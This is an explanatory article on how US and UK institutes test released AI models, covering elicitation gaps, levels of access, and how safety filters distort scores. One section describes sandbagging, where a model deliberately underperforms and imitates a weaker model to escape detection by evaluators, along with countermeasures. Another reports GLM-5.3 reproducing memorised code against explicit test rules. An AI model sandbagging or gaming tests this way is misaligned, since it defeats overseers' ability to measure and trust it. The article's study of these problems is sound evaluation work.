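# Elicitation and access limits in government testing of released AI models

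## What do governments test after a model is released, and what does a score tell them?

Several governments now run institutes that measure what AI models can do, especially in fields such as hacking and biology, where a capable model could help an attacker. The institutes do some of this testing before a model is released, with the developer's help, and the rest afterwards, when anyone can buy or download the model. In tests after release, they work with whatever access they can get, for days or weeks, on one copy and one version of the model. These limits affect the quality of elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can through prompts, tools, settings, more attempts or further training. A published score therefore depends on both the model and how the institute tested it.

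### Who tests released models, and why

The main published results come from two institutes. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Department of Commerce. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with a presidential order to rename AI. *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) describes the order's effects at NASA. The institute published the tests discussed here under its older name. Its tasks, listed on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include assessing both American and "adversary" systems and looking for backdoors in the latter. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025,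 has studied more than 30 leading systems since 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

The two have jointly tested one model, and CAISI builds some of its private tests with universities and other federal agencies. CAISI also needs computers large enough to run the biggest downloadable models. MeriTalk's *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews* describes a notice in which NIST asks private companies whether they could supply them.

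One reason governments test a released model is to check its developer's claims. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek published results showing its V4 Pro model performing about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, American models then about two months old. CAISI ran nine benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) that it had committed to beforehand, and found that V4 Pro performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Both sets of figures could be accurate, because the tests differed. DeepSeek chose which tests to report, and CAISI included some that DeepSeek had not featured and two that CAISI regarded as uncontaminated, meaning their tasks had not leaked into training data.

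Governments also want to know how capable foreign models and freely downloadable ones have become. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) cites the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models. The UK is interested partly in how long downloadable models take to catch up with hosted ones. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* treats this gap as a preparation period, when defenders can use the best hosted models before similar abilities reach everyone without the same safeguards. A developer cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, as it could a hosted one.

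Governments also test released models to get baselines, because a score means little without other models' scores to compare it with. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written in the institute's first year, describes periodically running automated tests on public systems for this purpose. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in November 2025, the model scored 56% on a set of software bugs. CAISI could compare that with the 55% scored by DeepSeek's V3.1, which it had tested earlier, and call the new model only a modest improvement. AISI gives another reason to retest a model after release, which is that its abilities can grow, for example if the developer adds web search or outsiders write better software around it.

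### What goes into a test

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers produced by training that determine its answers. The developer of a closed-weight model doesn't release the weights, so outsiders use the model through an API endpoint, a network address that receives a program's requests and returns the model's answers. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) involved both kinds. CAISI sent questions to the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services, but it downloaded GLM-5.2, made by the Beijing company Z.ai, and ran the model on CAISI's own cloud servers.

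Safeguards can be built into a model or into the system around it. If a user asks for working attack code and the model declines because it was trained to, the refusal is a model-level safeguard. A separate filter that stops the request before the model reads it is a system-level safeguard, and the developer can switch it off without changing the model. For its capability tests in the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI used versions of three American models with such filters off, but left every model's trained refusals in place.

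Many tests require a model to work through several steps. To break into a practice server, for example, it has to issue commands, read the output and try again. The software that lets it do this is called an agent scaffold. CAISI mostly uses a simple one called ReAct, in which the model reasons, uses a tool, reads the result and repeats. Better scaffolds can raise scores substantially. UK AISI found that in late 2024 the best scaffold by outside developers raised average success on SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, by almost 40% over a basic ReAct agent, though the difference has since narrowed.

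The token budget caps how many tokens (words or pieces of words) a model may read and write during one attempt. UK AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its short hacking tasks and 100 million per run on "The Last Ones", an attack on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to complete. On a pass-or-fail task, a model that runs out of tokens one step from the end scores zero, the same as a model that made no progress.

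Elicitation covers all the choices a tester makes about these things, even one as small as which prompt to use. For its mathematics tests of GLM-5.2, CAISI used a short instruction from Z.ai that asked for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score, in that order. Without that instruction, GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on the same problems.

### Why a score is a lower bound

The elicitation gap is $g = C - M$, where $M$ is the measured score and $C$ is the score that a skilled, well-resourced user could reach with the same model on the same tasks. Leaving aside luck and cheating, $g$ cannot be negative, because a better-equipped user could at least copy the testers' method. So $M$ is a lower bound on what the model can do, obtained under one configuration.

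This makes a success stronger evidence than a failure. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a later Moonshot AI model, completed all 32 steps of "The Last Ones" in one run out of ten. That one run shows that the model can do so in this simulated network, which has no active defenders. The same model never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious kind of exploit, on any of 41 browser vulnerabilities, whereas the strongest models achieved it on 20 on average. This result is good evidence that the task is hard for Kimi K3, but much weaker evidence that nobody could get it to succeed with other tools or a larger budget.

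UK AISI wrote that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to get as much capability out of a model as a well-motivated actor could, and it repeated in the later trends report that its tests may generally underestimate what such an actor could reach.

For a single model, then, the problem is simple enough: the truth is the score or something higher. Comparisons are harder. For two models A and B,

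$$M_A - M_B = (C_A - C_B) - (g_A - g_B).$$

The measured difference equals the true difference only when the two gaps are the same size. If one gap is much larger than the other, the measured order can be the reverse of the true order.

Suppose that, in expert hands, an invented model called Alder solves 70 tasks out of 100 and another called Birch solves 60. An institute has known Birch for months. Its developer has supplied a recommended prompt, and the testers have spent two weeks adjusting the tools and the budget, so Birch solves 57. Alder is newly released. The testers run it for three days with default settings and a small token budget, and it solves 50. Birch therefore scores 7 points higher, though Alder is really 10 points better, because the tests understate Alder by 20 points and Birch by only 3. Error bars would not reveal this error, since they measure how much a score would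 vary by chance under the same setup. Running Alder more times with the same settings would make the estimate of 50 more precise but would not bring it closer to 70.

Testing every model under the same conditions removes one source of unfairness, and CAISI controlled token budgets and scaffolds across its benchmarks in the V4 Pro comparison. But the same conditions can still understate some models more than others, because models differ in what suits them. With its mathematics prompt, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on one set of competition problems, against 97.1% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, a lead within the margin of error. If CAISI had barred special prompts for every model, and the loss on this set had been typical, GLM-5.2 would have scored roughly 89–94% and come out behind.

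Testers can sometimes at least say whether a score is likely to be too high or too low. UK AISI expects that its setup slightly underestimates open-weight models because it did not do specific tuning that might have improved their results. If the closed models were tested in a way that suited them better, the true gap between the two groups would be smaller than the published one, but if they were equally untuned, the two underestimates might roughly cancel.

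### Scores that come out too high

The lower-bound argument sets aside cheating and luck, but both affect scores in practice. UK AISI points out that elicitation can inflate a score when testers tune and test on the same tasks. If testers try 30 prompts on 50 problems and report the best result, part of the winning prompt's advantage will come from chance or quirks of those 50 problems and will disappear on new ones. AISI's solution, which is standard in machine learning, is to tune on one set of tasks and measure on another. CAISI took the same precaution when it tested whether attackers could hijack GLM-5.2 with instructions hidden in emails and documents. It picked the best of 31 public attacks for each model on a development set, then measured success on separate cases.

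Splitting the tasks protects against the tester's own tuning, but not against a model having seen the tasks or their answers in training. This is why CAISI keeps some tests private, including PortBench, in which a model has to rewrite a program in a different programming language. In CAISI's published figures, V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 5 points on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of software bugs, and by 16 on PortBench. The gap could be wider on PortBench because V4 Pro saw the public tasks in training or because it is bad at the kind of work PortBench tests, and these two results aren't enough to tell which.

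Irregular, a private security firm, found a clearer case when it tested GLM-5.3, Z.ai's successor to GLM-5.2. The model repeatedly reproduced code from memory after explicit instructions not to, so it reached correct answers while breaking the rules of the test. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports the firm's warning that a test which measures only success could miss this. Inflation and an elicitation gap can also affect the same score, because a model may get some answers from memory and miss others because of a poor scaffold. The total will not reveal either.

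### The published tests

The results below are for models that were already publicly available in some form when the institutes tested them. Several results are given as capability lag, the number of months between a model's release and the earlier release of a leading model that scored about the same. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic analysis by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), dates the most recent test, by CAISI, to 17 September. The Straits Times gives the estimated lag from that test.

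| Tester and date | Model | Subject tested | Headline finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's CAISI, September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Performance, cost, security, censorship, adoption | Behind the best US models on almost every benchmark |
| CAISI, December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Cyber, software, science, mathematics, censorship | Most capable Chinese model at its release, still behind leading US models |
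| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber, software, science, abstract reasoning, mathematics, cost | About 8 months behind the frontier |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General capability, cyber, agent security, safeguards | Overall similar to GPT-5.2 (December 2025); on cyber, to Opus 4.6 (February 2026) |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months behind closed models |
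| UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Cyber | Well below the newest leading models, above GLM-5.2 |
| CAISI, September 2026, as reported by The Straits Times | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | Most capable open-weight model on cyber, about 4 months behind US systems |

The months in the last column can't be read as a trend, because the tests behind them differ. The 8 months for V4 Pro cover five fields, while the 4 months for GLM-5.3 cover only cyber. The choice of tests matters even within one field. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, puts GLM-5.3 6 to 7 months behind on Epoch AI's own cyber index. The depth of testing also varies. UK AISI and CAISI published their Kimi K3 results a week after the model's release and describe them as preliminary. Their estimate of its overall cyber ability rests on a single benchmark, because the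 way the model was hosted restricted what they could run.

It is unclear whether CAISI will add to the list. In October 2026, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move there. *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, from the aggregator HeadTopics, reports that CAISI has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its regular assessments. It dates the halt to August or earlier, which is hard to reconcile with the GLM-5.3 assessment of 17 September.

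## What access can a government tester get to a model already on sale?

Testers had different levels of access in the published tests. CAISI had the weights of GLM-5.2 but not those of the American models, and UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before the public could download it. Better access lets a tester find out more about why a model scored badly. When a model is on sale, a government is guaranteed only the access that any customer gets.

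### From the public API to the weights

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies outside testers' access by how far they can see into a model. The paper is mainly about testing before release, but its scale also works for a model already on sale. A tester with no special arrangement has only the public API, with the developer's filters on. That is enough to learn what the product does for its customers, but it is a poor way to learn what the model could do, because filters can hide abilities and usage limits can keep samples too small.

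Black-box access means sending prompts and reading outputs without seeing the model's internals. A government tester with black-box access can still get much more than a customer does. The developer may supply a helpful-only version (one without refusal training), the full text of the model's reasoning, copies saved at earlier points in training, and a way to turn the filters on and off. With these, a tester can find out whether the model failed a task because of a refusal or a filter.

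Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals and some power to change them. A language model generates text by giving each possible next token a probability and then picking one. Grey-box testers can read those probabilities, change how the model picks, and fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples they choose. Some can also observe activations, the numbers that pass between the model's layers as it processes a prompt.

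Reading the probabilities makes some estimates far more precise. Suppose a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question 70% of the time. A black-box tester who asks 20 times has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 20} \approx 0.10$, so the estimate will often be off by about 10 percentage points. A tester who can see the probabilities gets the 70% from a single query. The probabilities help much less on a hacking task, because success depends on thousands of tokens in a row and the tester still has to run the whole attempt many times.

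White-box access lets a tester read and alter all of a model's activations, compute gradients (which show how a small change to each parameter would change the output) and train it towards any objective. It is the best way to look for backdoors and other behaviour that ordinary prompts rarely trigger. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access to it.

Charnock and colleagues combine these forms of access with information and time into three access levels:

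| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time | Might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with helpful-only version, full reasoning and filter switch | Built-in instructions, topics left out of training, safeguards in place | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Adds token probabilities, control over how the model picks tokens, and fine-tuning | Adds settings used in the product and a detailed account of the developer's own test methods | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
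| AL3 | Adds all activations, gradients and custom training objectives | Adds a breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | Step changes, or releases that hinge on the test |

They match the levels to three standards in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code asks for "appropriate" access, and they interpret AL1 as current best practice, AL2 as the state of the art and AL3 as something more innovative. They acknowledge that the Code can be read in other ways.

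A downloaded model fits none of the rows, because the tester has AL3's access to the model but may have less information about the training data and the developer's own tests than AL1 would provide.

Developers have reasons to withhold some access. Token probabilities can help a rival work out a closed model's size and design, and a malicious tester could use a helpful-only version to plan an attack. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks with measures borrowed from other industries, such as giving testers temporary accounts or having them work on site. Testers can also do some grey-box and white-box analysis through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly feasible for the leading companies.

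### The limits of a customer's account

Rate limits cap how much an account can send in a given time, and tests of AI agents use a lot of tokens. Testing one model with ten runs of "The Last Ones" can use a billion tokens, at up to 100 million per run. An account limited to 100,000 tokens a minute would need about a week to use that many.

A customer may also see only a summary of the model's reasoning, or none of it. Suppose a model gives up on a practice break-in after three commands. The full reasoning might show that it took the exercise for a real crime and decided to stop, or that it misread a network address and got stuck. A tester would draw different conclusions from each, but the commands and the final answer could be identical. Fine-tuning is often unavailable as well, though Microsoft's Azure service has let customers fine-tune GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

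It is also hard to keep test tasks secret when testing a hosted model, because every prompt passes through somebody else's computers. If the developer owns those computers, it could keep the tasks and train later models on them, even by accident. National security tests also reveal what a government knows and what it worries about. A tester with only a public API may therefore have to leave out its best private tests. Testers avoid this problem when they run a downloaded model on their own machines, since no data goes back to the developer.

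The seller's terms can forbid what a tester wants to do, such as writing attack code or probing the filters, and the seller can close the tester's account. It may not sell in the tester's country. Governments can cut off access too. In June 2026 a US export-control directive suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both for all customers to comply. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) reports that the government lifted the directive on 30 June. For about three weeks, a foreign institute that relied on an ordinary account could not have tested either model.

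### Cannot, or does not?

Even with no rate limit, black-box testing cannot always show whether a model that fails a task lacks the ability. The model may have the ability but not use it because the prompt did not bring it out, because it declines without indicating so, or because it deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. In its first year, UK AISI raised the concern that someone might manipulate AI systems to fail particular tests.

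Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, sets out a formal version of the problem. He describes each party by the inputs it can tell apart. If $P_A(s)$ is what an evaluator $A$ perceives when it receives input $s$, then $A$ cannot tell $s$ from $s'$ when

$$P_A(s) = P_A(s').$$

An evaluator $A$ has to treat two inputs alike if it cannot tell them apart, because its conclusions depend only on what it perceives. A model that can make every distinction $A$ can, and others, can ignore the extra ones and answer as a weaker model would. If it does this perfectly, $A$ cannot distinguish it from the weaker model by asking more questions. A weaker model cannot imitate a stronger one in this way, because it must give the same answer to any two inputs it cannot tell apart, and an evaluator that can tell them apart will notice if it tests both.

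So a behavioural test can establish that a model draws a distinction, but it can't rule one out unless the model cooperates. This is another reason to treat test results as a lower bound. The earlier argument was about testers who don't try hard enough, but here more work on prompts and tools makes no difference.

The proof covers only perfect imitation, and Mahran leaves open whether a real model could work out the answers it would need. In the experiment he cites, researchers fine-tuned models to imitate a weaker model only approximately. Approximate imitation can leave clues that a better evaluator might find.

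Fine-tuning is a more direct check. Suppose a model solves 30 of 100 break-in tasks, then solves 65 after testers briefly train it on 200 worked solutions to other tasks. That is very little training for a difficult skill, so the model probably had most of the ability already. If it had needed 200,000 examples, the testers would more likely have taught it something new. If brief training changes nothing, it becomes more likely, but not certain, that the model lacks the ability.

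A tester who has the model's weights can also add small random numbers to them. This usually damages the model and lowers its score. If the score rises instead, the noise has probably disrupted whatever was suppressing the model's performance. Mahran counts this rise among the published findings his theory can explain, and he predicts it will be smaller on tasks that need more layers of the network's processing. If he is right, the method may work worst on the hard tasks that matter most to governments. White-box testers can also train a probe, a small classifier that reads activations, to look for signs of underperformance.

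The kind of access matters even when nobody suspects a model of hiding anything. Moonshot AI says it removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, to make the model worse at hacking. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports the company's figures of 81.0% on an internal cyber benchmark, against 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. Nobody outside the company had verified them when the article was published. A black-box tester could check the lower score but would learn little about how easily the missing ability could be restored. With the weights, which Moonshot promised to release by 4 November 2026, a tester could fine-tune the model on hacking data and count how many examples it takes to recover the 9.5 points.

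### What UK AISI asks for

In its first year, UK AISI published a list of what it needs to test a model. It wants a helpful-only version alongside the public one, the ability to turn safeguards on and off, and fine-tuning through an API. It also wants regular technical discussions, before and during a test, with the company staff most experienced in evaluating the model. These would cover elicitation methods, safeguards and the company's own results. If the company measured 80% on a kind of task where the institute measured 50%, for example, the institute would know to look for a fault in its own setup. Finally, the institute wants enough time to test and guarantees that the company will not log the tests.

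On Charnock and colleagues' scale, access to a helpful-only version and the ability to turn off filters count as black-box access, and only fine-tuning counts as grey-box. AISI did not ask for token probabilities, activations or weights. A developer could therefore meet every request, and AISI would still be unable to add noise to the model's weights or read its activations, as it can with any model it downloads.

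If a model's weights are open, testers can get most of this access without anyone's permission. The developer doesn't see their prompts, the hosted product's filters don't apply, and they can fine-tune the model as they like. Fine-tuning often lets them make their own helpful-only version, and UK AISI describes refusal training as often easy to reverse with access to the weights. They don't get to talk with the developer, so they may miss details as useful as the mathematics prompt that CAISI took from Z.ai.

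### Who gets more, and on what basis

In the United States, extra access depends mostly on the developer's consent. By May 2026, five developers had voluntary agreements with CAISI. In August, the White House followed with a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models, according to Stanciuc (2026), *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. CAISI also has a small budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

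The agreements have still produced access that no customer could buy. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have given both institutes several versions of their filters, along with details of how the filters work and their known weaknesses. CAISI also tested the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 during the export-control episode in June, and judged them "extraordinarily strong" before the government lifted its directive. That test may have been formally voluntary, but Anthropic had a strong incentive to help because both products were off the market.

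UK AISI has no power to compel developers either, and works through partnerships with them. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that, with their safeguards disabled, two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took over a well-defended practice network in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. If AISI had tested through the public API, it could not have been sure whether a failure came from the models or from their filters.

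This kind of access can disappear quickly, and parties other than the developer can withdraw it. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) repeats a Telegraph report that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to share unreleased models with AISI, then reversed the decision by October. The account relies on one newspaper and concerns only unreleased models. AISI could have tested those models as a customer after release, but without most of the access on its list.

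The European Commission has legal powers to obtain access. The AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for models that pose systemic risk, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to judge compliance when the information it has obtained from the developer is not enough. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and it can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. Under Article 101, it can fine a developer that does not provide access up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers cover any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, including American and Chinese companies.

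Article 92 does not mention helpful-only versions or fine-tuning, so the Commission might have to argue that they count as "appropriate" means. No published evaluation under the article is known so far. The Code of Practice is more specific about models already on sale. Charnock and colleagues read it as requiring signatories to give outside evaluators the versions with the fewest safeguards, and the models' reasoning, to monitor risks after release.

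Some private testers may now see more of a closed model than any government does. OpenAI has agreed to open its internal systems to Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says that, depending on the test, they can receive materials and support including model checkpoints, source code, training data and discussions with OpenAI's engineers. Goodfire's researchers will analyse models inside the company during training. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues had found no case of an outside evaluator trying white-box access on a closed model, so this arrangement may be the first. OpenAI made the agreement partly because it had promised independent assessments in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American companies signed voluntarily in September. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord.

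A government with neither agreements nor legal powers has much less access. It can buy access to a closed model, test it with the filters on and try to get round them, but the score it publishes may be far below what the model can do. It can also hire a private firm or rely on other governments' reports, though CAISI has stopped publishing new ones. CAISI and UK AISI face the same limits when a foreign developer sells a model through an API without releasing the weights, as Moonshot did for a short time in July 2026. With an open-weight model, such a government can do nearly everything CAISI can do with the same download, if it has the computers and staff.

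### The Kimi K3 test

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 through its own apps and API. Its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (Moonshot AI, 2026), promised the full weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment on 23 July, four days before that deadline, so they most likely tested a copy on someone else's servers. They ran only a selection of their cyber tests "due to the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", and did not explain those specifics.

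One plausible explanation is a shortage of computing power. Demand for Kimi K3 was so heavy that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling it, according to *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026). Another is secrecy. The published results do not include AISI's private short tasks, such as the 70 it used on GLM-5.2, and the institutes may not have wanted to send those to servers they did not control. But they did run "The Last Ones", which is also AISI's own, so secrecy can hardly be the whole explanation. Neither institute has confirmed either reason.

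The results they did get put Kimi K3 between the best open-weight model of the previous month and the leading American models:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, average score on 41 browser vulnerabilities | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| "The Last Ones", average step reached out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The ExploitBench figures are from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, which gives them to one decimal place. Carnegie Mellon University developed ExploitBench, which is public. Kimi K3 fully completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten runs. This is a very rough guide to its reliability, since the exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 0.3% to 45%.

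Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so widespread refusal is unlikely to explain the 44-point shortfall on ExploitBench. Without the weights, the testers could not have fine-tuned the model or added noise to it to check whether it could score higher. They warned that their overall estimate, based on ExploitBench alone, was less certain than their estimates for other models.

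Moonshot has since released Kimi K3's weights under its own licence. TechInformed reports that the licence places extra conditions on large companies that sell access to the model, but not on internal use, so it probably would not stop a government from testing the model on its own machines. The model's size is a bigger obstacle. Its 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 2.8 terabytes of memory even at one byte each, and processing prompts would require more.

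UK AISI announced in July that it would test Kimi K3 on the same basis as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro once the weights were out, but it appears not to have published such a test by early December. UK AISI and CAISI updated their joint assessment on 12 August without explaining the changes. The updated version still describes the release of the weights as a future event and still bases the overall estimate on one benchmark.

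Irregular, a private firm, tested Kimi K3 without using Moonshot's API. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the firm ran the model on a self-hosted system and used three sets of its own tests, ranging from short technical tasks to open-ended searches for vulnerabilities in real software. Kimi K3 did well on the short tasks and was particularly good at turning partial access to a system into a complete attack. Because Irregular and the two governments used different tasks, the firm's results cannot show how much higher Kimi K3 would have scored on the governments' tasks with better access.

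## How do safety filters change what a test measures?

If a developer's filter stops a model halfway through a practice computer break-in, the model's score drops even though its ability hasn't changed. Testers therefore need the filters off to measure what the model can do, and on to measure how well the whole product, including its filters, resists misuse.

### What can happen to a test request

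Suppose a tester asks a hosted model to find a flaw in a practice program and write code that exploits it. The model may refuse because its developer trained it to. It usually writes a sentence or two saying it won't help. The test software checks for a working exploit, finds none, and records a failure.

A classifier may also block the request. This is a separate, usually smaller model that judges whether the prompt or the answer is dangerous. The tester may then get an error message, an empty reply or half an answer. The effect on the score depends on the test software. Some programs count an error as a failed attempt, which can lower the model's score. Others treat it as a network failure and retry the request or leave the task out of the results, so the block may not be recorded.

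On a long task, the service may end the session partway through. Many long tests give partial credit, so the result looks like an ordinary middling score. If a filter ended an attack on "The Last Ones" after step 11, the score would be 11 out of 32 steps, the same as GLM-5.2's average without a filter. UK AISI warns that it cannot tell from such results whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not sustain a long plan. When filters are on, testers also have to rule out the possibility that a filter ended the session.

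A service can also pass a suspicious request to another model, typically a weaker one. This is the hardest case to notice because the tester gets a normal-looking answer and there are no refusals to count. Suppose a service passes 25 of 100 tasks, chosen at random, to an older model that solves 40% of them, while the main model solves 60% of the other 75. The combined score is 55%, but the main model alone would score about 60% and the older model about 40%. To find the problem, the tester has to check which model produced each answer, if the service provides that information, or ask the developer. The switch can also distort a safeguard test, because a grader may record that the main model complied with a request it never received.

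Testers can catch most refusals, blocks and cut-offs by reading the transcripts and logging every error. They can then publish how many tasks each model solved, how many it failed and how many were blocked.

### How to score a blocked task

Suppose a model would solve 60 of 100 tasks with no filter, and a filter blocks 25 of the tasks at random. The model solves 60% of the remaining 75, or 45 tasks. If the tester counts blocked tasks as failures, the model scores 45%. If the tester excludes them, it scores 60%, the same as without the filter. Another model, tested without a filter, solves 50 of the 100 tasks. It ranks 5 points ahead of the first model if blocked tasks count as failures, but 10 points behind if they are excluded.

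A tester who doesn't know how the filter chose those 25 tasks can only give a range. The model might have failed all of them or solved all of them, so its unfiltered score is somewhere from 45 to 70. With $N$ tasks, of which the model solved $S$ and the filter blocked $B$, the unfiltered score $U$ satisfies

$$\frac{S}{N} \le U \le \frac{S+B}{N}.$$

The rival's score of 50 falls inside the range, so these results cannot show which model is better. Repeating the test won't narrow the range if the filter blocks the same tasks each time.

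Dropping the blocked tasks gives the right score here only because the filter picked them at random. Suppose instead that 40 of the tasks are easy and 60 are hard, and that the model solves 90% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones. Without the filter, it solves 36 + 24 = 60 tasks, as before. If the filter blocks 25 hard tasks, the model solves 36 easy tasks and 14 of the remaining 35 hard ones. Its score is 50 out of 75, or 67%, which is 7 points too high because the remaining tasks are easier on average. If the filter blocks 20 easy tasks and 5 hard ones, the model solves 40 out of 75, or 53%, which is 7 points too low.

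The size of the error follows from the share of tasks blocked, $b$, the model's success rate on the tasks it could attempt, $p_a$, and the rate it would have had on the blocked ones, $p_b$. If $D$ is the score after dropping,

$$D - U = b\,(p_a - p_b).$$

Dropping blocked tasks is fair when the model would have done equally well on them and on the rest. That is unlikely in hacking tests. Developers design cyber filters to stop the most dangerous work, such as writing exploits, and much of that work is difficult. Long tasks also give a filter more chances to intervene. If a filter has a 1% chance of stopping the session at each message, independently of the others, it will stop about 10% of ten-message tasks and about 95% of 300-message tasks. CAISI's limit on ExploitBench is 300 messages per task.

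A tester can partly correct for this by estimating how the model would have done on the blocked tasks. In the example with 25 blocked hard tasks, the model solved 90% of the easy tasks and 40% of the hard tasks it attempted. Applying those rates to all 100 tasks gives 60 again. Item response theory (IRT), a statistical method that estimates models' ability and tasks' difficulty together, allows a finer correction. CAISI used IRT to fill in missing results when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on a set of hacking puzzles, and arrived at a score of 32%. It did not explain why results were missing, so the cause may not have been filters or refusals.

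The correction assumes that the model would do as well on the blocked tasks as on other tasks of the same difficulty. Suppose a filter blocks mostly reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. If the model is unusually good at reverse engineering, the corrected score will still be too low.

### The two configurations in CAISI's GLM-5.2 tests

CAISI avoided much of this problem with GLM-5.2 by testing American models under two configurations:

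| Tests | American closed models | GLM-5.2 | Question the tests address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Filters off, trained refusals on | No filters, trained refusals on | What can the model do? |
| Safeguards and agent security | Filters on, as sold to the public | No filters, trained refusals on | What will the model help with, or fall for, as people receive it? |

CAISI lists Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as models it ran with filters off in the capability tests. GLM-5.2 had no filters either, so the comparison was fair in that respect. This choice favours the American models compared with testing the products on sale, because filters would mostly have lowered their scores. It is better suited to measuring how far behind Chinese developers are in making capable models than to judging which model would give an ordinary criminal more help today, since ordinary customers can't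 buy the unfiltered versions of the American models.

Safety filters can change which model scores higher on a test. On ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% with its filters off, nearly twice GLM-5.2's score. If a filter had blocked a random half of GPT-5.5's attempts before they earned any credit, GPT-5.5 would have scored about 20%, slightly below GLM-5.2.

CAISI did run ten ExploitBench tasks on the public versions, but there it counted how many messages each model completed, out of a maximum of 300, before the model refused to continue or a filter blocked it. GLM-5.2 never refused. The count shows how soon the safeguards took effect, but an average can hide large differences between attempts. An average of 150 could mean that every attempt stopped halfway, or that half of them stopped at once and the rest ran to the end. The difference matters to someone trying to build an exploit, because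 in the second case half of their attempts would run to the end without being stopped.

Because CAISI did not test any copy with the trained refusals removed, its scores understate the capabilities of whichever models refuse more. Refusals probably did little to lower GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score, because it refused none of the ten tasks CAISI checked. CAISI does not report how often the American models still refused once their filters were off. If they refused at all often, leaving the refusals on favoured GLM-5.2 in the capability tests. Testing helpful-only versions of all the models would have shown whether GLM-5.2 had this advantage.

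In the safeguard tests, leaving refusals on makes an open-weight model look safer than it may be in practice. People who download GLM-5.2 can remove its refusals, so CAISI calls the model's safeguard results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse it. Customers of the closed American products can't edit the weights, so the results for those products are closer to what customers would experience.

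CAISI matched GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2 overall and with Opus 4.6 on cyber. Neither GPT-5.2 nor Opus 4.6 is among the three models that CAISI lists as tested with filters off, and CAISI does not state how it configured them for the capability tests. If filters lowered Opus 4.6's score, then GLM-5.2 is further behind in cyber than the match suggests.

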